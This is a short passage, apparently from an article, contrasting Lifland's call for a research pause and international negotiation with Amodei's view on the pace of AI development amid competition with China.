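Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause research soon while governments negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei and Lifland both accept that delay has downsides and that China matters. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and nobody can find that out by reviewing a single model.
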